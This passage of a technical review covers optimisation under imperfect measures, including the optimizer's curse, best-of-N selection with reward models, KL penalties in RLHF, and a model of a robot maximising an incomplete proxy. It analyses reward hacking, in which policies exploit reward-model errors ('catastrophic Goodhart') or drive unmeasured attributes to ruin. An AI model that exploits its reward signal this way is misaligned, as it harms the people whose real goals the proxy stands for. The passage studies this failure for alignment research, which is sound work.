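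The fits also cannot distinguish γ = 1 from γ = 2, although the argument that a representation does not depend on the size of its environment requires γ = 1. Near the critical point, the two cases differ noticeably only in the range of log p that the states cover. For 25 units, this range is roughly 6 at γ = 2 and roughly 17 at γ = 1, according to the formulas in the paper's appendix. Much wider layers would separate the two cases better, but would need far more images to fill the range.

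High relevance may not require criticality. In *The Jᵢ,ⱼ = ±J Ising learning machine*, Duranthon and Marsili (2019) studied systems of two-valued units in which every pair is connected with the same strength but either sign. They calculated the relevance of every such system with up to nine units. Those with the highest relevance had mostly positive connections, with the few negative ones concentrated on a small group of units. For larger systems, they found an architecture that may learn well without being fine-tuned to a critical point. None of these systems were trained on data, so the result shows that such machines are possible but not that training produces them.

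All of these networks are tiny by current standards, and both types predate the transformers used in today's language models. The results are best treated as historical until someone shows that they also hold for current models.

### New images from the same source

Xie and Marsili presented each network with its training dataset. A new image from the same source is the weakest form of unseen input, and a mechanism much like freezing in the Random Energy Model determines whether a system can handle it. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) studies diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

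In their simplified version, each pixel has access only to a noisy patch around it. It assigns each training image a probability of being the one behind the patch, and takes the average of that pixel over the training images, weighted by these probabilities. If there are D training images and the patch carries I bits of information about the original image, the entropy of this guess is, for large systems,

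log₂ D − I if this is positive, and 0 otherwise

When the entropy is zero, a single training image has nearly all the weight and the model copies it. As in the Random Energy Model, the outcome depends on whether there are enough candidates to compete with the best one. With 60,000 training images, a patch that carries 12 bits leaves about 4 bits of uncertainty, or about 15 equally likely images. A patch that carries 20 bits leaves none, and avoiding memorisation would take more than a million images.

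In one demonstration, patches 15 pixels wide restored a training image perfectly but an unseen image badly. Patches 5 pixels wide avoided memorisation but removed the noise poorly, and a width of 7 worked best. Using fewer variables can help here because the training data are limited. In the earlier theory of prediction, where the modeller knew u exactly, dropping a known variable did not help.

The simplified model also predicts the individual images that current architectures, including diffusion transformers, generate early in training. On four standard datasets, the agreement peaked at an r² of about 0.9 after roughly 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined. Hunt and colleagues caution that their theory leaves out other effects of architecture and training.

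The unseen images come from the same distribution as the training images. If they came from a different camera or showed different kinds of objects, the formula would not apply without changes.

### Environments as random effects

A feature that is relevant in one source of data can mislead a network when the source changes. Marsili and Roudi give the example of a network that distinguishes dogs from cats in photographs, where dogs appear outdoors more often than cats do. The background is then a relevant feature, since "relevance is frequency". It helps with new photographs of the same kind, but it would mislead the network in an animal shelter, where both are indoors. Relevance alone cannot separate such features from the shape of the animal, because it is based only on frequencies from one environment.

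Data from several environments contain the missing information. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) studies how to use labelled examples from several sources, such as hospitals or laboratories, to predict well in sources absent from the training data. Many existing methods look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every source. With chest X-rays, such a method would keep the signs of pneumonia and discard the marks of a particular scanner. But if hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, no features of the image have the same relation to the label in every hospital.

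Slavutsky and Blei therefore include the hospital's effect as a random number. For a yes-or-no label, their model is

P(yes | x, hospital) = 1 / (1 + exp(−h(x) − b)), with b drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ²

A neural network shared by all hospitals computes h(x), and a random intercept b shifts the score of every image from one hospital by the same amount. During training, all the images from a hospital share one draw of b, and the fit averages over its possible values. For a new hospital, b is unknown, so the model averages over the whole Gaussian, which has standard deviation σ. By a calculation that is not in the paper, an image with h(x) = 2 has a predicted probability of 0.88 if σ is 0, 0.84 if σ is 1, and 0.78 if σ is 2.

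The yes-or-no decision does not change, because the averaged probability is above 1/2 exactly when h(x) is positive. The random effect can improve decisions only by changing the h(x) that the network learns.

This is a random function in the sense used so far, but it is very different from Marsili's. His v takes a new independent value at every configuration, whereas b takes one value for a whole environment. Also, nothing optimises over b, so it is more like the farmer's weather than the job a person chooses along with a city.

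Slavutsky and Blei also define robustness. For each environment, they measure how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two agree. They average this over inputs and over environments, including those not in the training data. A representation is robust if some predictor built on it achieves the lowest average possible within the chosen class of models, and ε-robust if some predictor built on it comes within ε of that minimum.

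The average error has three parts. One comes from information about the label that the representation discards, and another from the limited class of predictors. The third remains even for a perfect model, because the image does not determine the environment. Suppose half of all hospitals would diagnose pneumonia from a certain X-ray with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.5. If nothing in the image identifies the hospital, the best single prediction is 0.7, which is wrong at every hospital and has an average divergence of 0.10. A representation can therefore be robust by this definition and still predict poorly at every hospital. The definition also assumes that new environments come from the same population as the old ones, and it does not protect against the worst case.

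### Tests in new environments

Slavutsky and Blei compare their model with ordinary training, which ignores environments, and with methods that look for invariant features. In a simulation with 50 training environments and 50 new ones, the random-intercept model's error was very close to the best possible when the environment added a constant. When the environment's effect also depended on the input, the model still had the lowest error of the methods they tried, but that error was further from the best possible.

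The second test uses coloured digits. The label depends on whether the digit is even or odd and, in one version, also on its colour. The effect of colour has the same direction in all three training environments and the opposite direction in most of the new ones. The random-intercept model came closest to the best possible accuracy in every test environment.

Slavutsky and Blei attribute this partly to its ability to keep useful information about colour, but the accuracies cannot show that. In one training environment, the probability of label 1 is 0.9 or 0.6 for an even digit, depending on its colour, and 0.4 or 0.1 for an odd digit. The best guess is therefore 1 for even digits and 0 for odd ones, whatever their colour, and the same is true in all the other environments. A method can reach the best possible accuracy while ignoring colour.

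In the third test, models predict whether a molecule is active in a laboratory screening test. Molecules are grouped by their core structure, and the new environments are groups that were not in the training data. The random-intercept model had the highest accuracy in all four screening tests. It also had the lowest Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the Brier score of a constant forecast, assuming that the accuracy in the second column equals the share of the more common outcome.

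| Screening test | Accuracy, random intercept | Best accuracy, other methods | Brier score, random intercept | Brier score, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBA-588342 | 0.908 ± 0.007 | 0.884 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| PCBA-686979 | 0.828 ± 0.000 | 0.790 | 0.149 | 0.142 |
| PCBA-504332 | 0.866 ± 0.000 | 0.728 | 0.120 | 0.116 |
| PCBA-686978 | 0.771 ± 0.002 | 0.727 | 0.193 | 0.177 |

In two of the four, the accuracy is the same to three decimals in every repetition, which could happen if the model gives nearly every molecule the same label. In that case, its advantage would come mainly from avoiding the other methods' confident mistakes, and it would have learned little about which molecules are active. The share of active molecules in the new groups would show whether this is the case.

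The last test, on images of tissue that may contain tumours, is closest to the hospital example. On hospitals outside the training data, the random-intercept model again had the highest accuracy and the best probabilities. Nobody knows whether these hospitals differ in how they label tumours or only in staining and scanning, so the result supports the method but doesn't show that its assumption about hospitals is correct.

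The networks in this work are also small. The coloured-digit network has two hidden layers of 32 units, and the tissue network has two convolutional layers. The number of environments matters at least as much as network size, because each environment provides only one draw of b. The three training environments for the coloured digits therefore provide very little information about σ, however many images each one contains.

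Slavutsky and Blei acknowledge that a single added number cannot represent every way environments differ. For example, a new scanner might make small tumours harder to see without affecting large ones. To describe this, b would have to depend on the image, and the modeller would have to decide how smoothly it varies from one image to the next.

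## What happens when only the known part is optimised

In the theory so far, the system maximises the whole objective, while the modeller only predicts the result or learns from it. But people also act on their models, and they train machines to maximise whatever they can measure. Someone who picks a city using an index of living standards maximises only the known part. How much they lose by doing this depends on how the measure is related to the true value.

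### Incomplete measures and noisy measures

A measure can be incomplete, so that

true value = measure + unmeasured part

or it can be noisy, so that

measure = true value + error

These are easy to confuse. An illustrative calculation, not taken from any paper, shows the difference. Suppose a decision maker picks the option with the highest measure out of 1,000, and the two terms on the right are independent standard Gaussian draws for each option. The highest of 1,000 such draws averages 3.24, and the highest of 1,000 sums of two draws averages √2 times as much, or 4.58.

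| Average | Incomplete measure | Noisy measure |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of the chosen option | 3.24 | 4.58 |
| True value of the chosen option | 3.24 | 2.29 |
| True value of the best option | 4.58 | 3.24 |

Someone who knows u(s) has an incomplete measure of the objective. If the unmeasured part has mean zero at every option, it also averages zero at the chosen option, because it had no influence on the choice. On average, the decision maker gets the measured value and loses only by missing better options. No other rule based on the measure alone has a higher average than choosing the option with the highest measured value, however heavy the tail of the unmeasured part.

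Another condition is that nobody can adjust the unknown variables afterwards. In the earlier example, maximising u leads to option A, which is worth 5, although option B is worth 8 to someone who can choose t.

Picking the highest score on a noisy measure favours options with large positive errors. Value and error have the same distribution here, so on average each contributes half of the winning score.

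Correlation can't distinguish the two situations, because the measure has a correlation of 0.71 with the true value in both. The choices are also equally good. In both columns, the chosen option is at 2.29 standard deviations of the true value and the best option is at 3.24. With Gaussian variables, a noisy measure leads to false expectations but not to a worse choice. With other distributions, it can also make the choice worse.

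The known part u is by definition an incomplete measure, and any estimate of it is also noisy. For example, a modeller who infers u from counts makes large errors for rare states. The state with the highest estimate is then likely to be one the modeller has overestimated.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 1. Every estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With 30 options, the highest estimate averages about 2.

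The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ. If the three true values are one unit apart, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave this overestimate as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof, with no assumption about tails or independence, that the chosen option's true value is on average no higher than its estimate. The chosen option has the highest estimate and the best option has the highest true value, so the true value minus the estimate is never larger for the chosen option than for the best one. Since the estimates are unbiased, this difference averages zero for the best option, so it averages zero or less for the chosen one.

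Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The decision maker puts a prior distribution on the true values, calculates the expected true value of each option given its estimate, and ranks the options by the result. In the example with 1,000 options, this halves every score. The winner stays the same, but the decision maker now expects a value of 2.29, which is what the winner yields on average.

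The ranking can change if some estimates are more accurate than others. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. An option with a score of 4 and an error variance of 3 has an expected value of 1. An option with a score of 2 and an error variance of 1/3 has an expected value of 1.5, so it is the better choice despite its lower score.

The correction works only if the prior is right. Someone who believes the true values have variance 4 when it is really 1 will expect 3.67 from the winner and still get 2.29. A decision maker without a reliable prior can use one set of estimates to choose and an independent set to evaluate the choice, as people do when they test a trained model on fresh data. This removes the disappointment but doesn't improve the choice.

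*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model systems that repeatedly propose changes and keep the one that tests best. If a share h² of the variance in measured gains is real, the best of K proposals overstates its gain by

(1 − h²)σκ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains and κ is the average maximum of K standard Gaussian draws. With h² = 1/2, σ = √2 and K = 1,000, this is again 2.29.

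Requiring a positive test result before accepting a change can increase the overstatement. For example, a change that does harm of size e, tested with noise of standard deviation e, passes about 16% of the time. When it passes, the test overstates its effect by 1.53e on average, so the change looks like an improvement of 0.53e.

### How the tail of the error matters

An extreme score can come from a high value or a large error, and which is more likely depends on how fast large errors become rare. Suppose half of all answers are right, with value 1, and half are wrong, with value 0. An answer's score is its value plus an independent error x, whose density is proportional to exp(−|x|^γ). The table gives the probability that an answer is right given its score (own calculation).

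| Tail exponent γ | Score 1 | Score 3 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.993 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1/2 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

A wrong answer needs an error of 10 to score 10, while a right answer needs an error of 9. The larger error is much rarer at γ = 2 but only slightly rarer at γ = 1/2, so at γ = 1/2 an extreme score gives almost no information about whether the answer is right.

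*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for values with an upper limit. It studies best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model, a network trained to score answers, picks one. As N grows, the average value of the chosen answer approaches the maximum if the reward model's error is independent and Gaussian. It levels off below the maximum if the error has exponential tails, and returns to the average of a random answer if the tails are heavier.

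Quality may not fall back until there are many candidates. In simulations with power-law errors, Gui and colleagues found that quality fell within 512 candidates when the tails were heavy enough. With the thinnest power-law tail they tried, quality was still rising at 512, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall.

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) estimate how selective it is safe to be if the error follows a power law. Even when the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, they advise against selecting fewer than the top 14% of options. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

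Error that is independent of an option's true value can't make selection worse on average than a random choice, however heavy the error's tail. If we hold the errors and the competing options fixed, raising an option's true value can only help it win. The winner's expected value is therefore at least the average value of all options. Heavy tails can still wipe out the gains from selection.

### Penalties for departing from a base policy

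Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fit a reward model to human judgements and then train the language model to produce responses with a high reward. Since the reward model makes errors, they also subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original model, called the base policy.

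*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether this penalty protects against errors in the reward. It models the reward as true value plus error and defines a tail as heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential. For the tails used here, this means γ is below 1.

Their first theorem says that if rewards under the base policy have a heavy tail and a finite mean, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof raises the probability of rewards above a level t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. Numbers for c = 10, which are not in the paper, show why this costs so little:

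| Tail exponent γ | Divergence at t = 10,000 | Divergence at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

At t = 10,000 and γ = 1/2, the new policy behaves like the base policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces a response with an enormous reward. By a second theorem, if the true value has a light tail, its average can hardly change at such a small divergence. Nearly all of the extra reward then comes from error, and the new policy is no more useful than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

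The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that they are not the only policies with a high reward, and training may not find them.

For light-tailed error that is independent of the true value, they prove that the average true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the true value has no upper limit. The reason is easy to see from the form of the optimal policy. With a penalty of strength b, this policy multiplies the base probability of each response by a factor proportional to

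exp(reward/b) = exp(value/b) × exp(error/b)

Because value and error are independent, the distribution of values shifts as it would without error. If the values are standard Gaussian, their average becomes 1/b.

This argument needs a slightly stronger condition than the theorem states. The paper counts an exponential tail as light, but if the error has an exponential tail with scale 1, there is no optimal policy once b is below 1, because the penalised reward has no upper limit. As b falls to 1, the average value rises only to 1. The theorem holds for tails thinner than exponential, so γ = 1 is again the boundary case. The paper's related result on selecting responses above a reward threshold has the same condition.

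Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly Gaussian. Its rewards for 30,000 random strings of tokens were harder to classify but showed no clear sign of a heavy tail.

They also searched directly for token sequences with very high rewards. If 1% of responses used the best sequence, the average reward would rise by less than 0.03, with a divergence of about 13. Catastrophic Goodhart would require far larger rewards at a far smaller divergence.

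Both models are small by current standards, and a sample of 16,000 can't show what happens to one response in a million. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores changes the average result of best-of-N selection by at most Nδ times the range of values. With 1,000 candidates, a flaw in the top millionth changes the average by at most 0.1% of the range. An optimiser that searches much harder could still find the flaw.

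Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, confirm that the usual penalty can fail and propose one based on the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to responses that become many times more probable than before. In the example with γ = 1/2 and t = 10,000, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is only 0.09, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 86 (this calculation is not in their paper). Zhang and colleagues prove that their penalty keeps the expected reward finite under heavy tails. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, but it adds no information about which responses are good.

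A developer can also cap the reward, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this causes other problems when the true value has a heavy tail. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

### When the error depends on the value

In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that more optimisation against a reward model reduced quality. This should not happen if reward models have light tails and their errors are independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think it probably happens because the errors depend on the true value, and they give an example in which even an unbiased, light-tailed error is harmful.

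In this example, the true value is a standard Gaussian. The error is zero unless the value lies between −1 and 1, where the error is Gaussian with variance 4. A score of 20 almost certainly comes from a large error, so the value behind it cannot exceed 1, however high the score. (Kwa and colleagues give the limiting value as 0. It is actually 1, because a value near 1 needs slightly less help from the error.)

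Gui and colleagues generalise this. If the error is Gaussian but its variance depends on the true value, extreme scores come from the value at which the variance is largest. A reward model that is accurate for good answers and erratic for terrible ones will therefore select terrible ones, whereas a random choice would give an average result. In one simulation that failed in this way, the score's rank accuracy was still 0.83, so accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to accuracy on the highest-scoring ones.

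*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when the decline sets in. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers are both Gaussian, and right answers have the higher mean μ_c but the smaller standard deviation σ_c. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

candidates, where μ_w and σ_w are the mean and standard deviation for wrong answers. If the means differ by 1, this is about 7 candidates when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. A modest difference in spread can thus go unnoticed in small tests. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) has an exact example in which best-of-n selection first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then drives it towards 0.10.

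Such failures seem to be uncommon at the scale people have tested. Gui and colleagues analysed public sets of 32 answers per question, covering 65 combinations of task and reward model. They found few failures at the top of the ranking, all in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, one reward model scored the answers without the questions. Its accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and fell by about 6 percentage points by 256. But accuracy didn't clearly decline when the question was masked instead of left out, so missing information alone doesn't explain the failure.

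Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that dependence can matter more than tails. Let the goal and the error be jointly Gaussian, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the average goal is about

m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Suppose the score is the goal plus an error. If the goal varies more than the error, the expected value of the goal always rises with the score. Otherwise it can fall. For example, if the goal has variance a = 1, the error has variance b = 4 and their covariance is c = −1.5, each extra unit of score lowers the expected value of the goal by a quarter of a unit, although the goal and the error both have tails as thin as a Gaussian's.

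In the other example, options with a low goal tend to have large errors, and the errors follow a power law. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is thinner. At a threshold of 100, the average goal is about 1/10,000 if the chance of an error above x falls as x^(−2), and about 1/100,000,000 if it falls as x^(−4). The rule that thinner tails are safer therefore depends on the error being independent of the goal.

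### Omitted attributes that share resources

Negative dependence arises when measured and unmeasured attributes compete for the same resources. A school that teaches only to the exam takes time away from everything else. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this with a model of a person who instructs a robot.

The state of the world has L attributes, and the person's utility increases with each of them. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses more of them. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person can't list everything that matters, so the robot maximises a proxy that increases with only some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

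The first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation converges to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, which would increase the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each (the paper gives no starting values). If the system gradually shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the proxy rises steadily from 2 to 14.1. Utility rises from 16 to 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and then falls to 14.1,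 when the omitted two reach zero.

A second theorem gives two conditions for unlimited harm. Going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The first condition holds, for example, if each attribute contributes separately to both utility and resource use, each extra unit uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

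The harm can grow quickly. In an example that is not from the paper, attribute A is measured, attribute K is omitted, A + K can be at most 0, and utility is −exp(−A) − exp(−K). At A = K = 0, utility is −2. Raising A to 3 pushes K down to −3 and utility to about −20. At A = 5 and K = −5, utility is about −148. If utility were simply A + K, the same shift would do no harm, because a unit of one attribute would always make up for a unit of the other.

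### Why an independent random function misses this harm

If v(t|s) is an independent random function, it has the same distribution at every s, so a modeller who pushes u to an extreme value should expect the unknown part to stay at its usual average. But when the measured and omitted attributes share resources, the average of the omitted ones falls as the measured ones rise. Changing the tail exponent does not capture this fall, because it changes how much the unknown part varies, not how its average depends on s.

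Formally, this fall belongs in the known part, since u(s) is the expected value of the whole objective given s. Someone who knew u would stop before the fall. But people maximise what they measure, which can match u in all the data they have.

Suppose utility is the sum of ten attributes, one measured and nine omitted, and their squares may add up to at most 100 (this example is again invented). In the past, each attribute has varied independently between 0 and 3. Even with all ten at 3, the squares add up to only 90, so the limit has never mattered. The omitted attributes have averaged 13.5 in total, whatever the value of the measured one, and an independent random function fits these data perfectly. A modeller who relies on it will raise the measured attribute to 10 and expect a utility of 23.5. The limit then forces all the omitted attributes to zero, and utility is 10, down from a past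 average of 15.

In Marsili's theory, the system sets the unknown variables, t, to maximise the whole objective, so they always end up favourable to it. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also sets the attributes that its proxy omits, but only to free resources for increasing the proxy.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" discusses two remedies. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its current value, and the proxy equals the true utility with those values held fixed, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, the person can regularly revise the proxy to include the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement as long as those attributes yield strictly more than the rest, the robot wastes nothing, and it changes the world slowly enough between revisions. Combining the two approaches leads to the best possible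 state under some further conditions on utility and resources.

Both remedies require somebody to keep track of the omitted attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of them. If nobody has thought of an attribute, a person could at most notice that something had gone wrong and switch the robot off.
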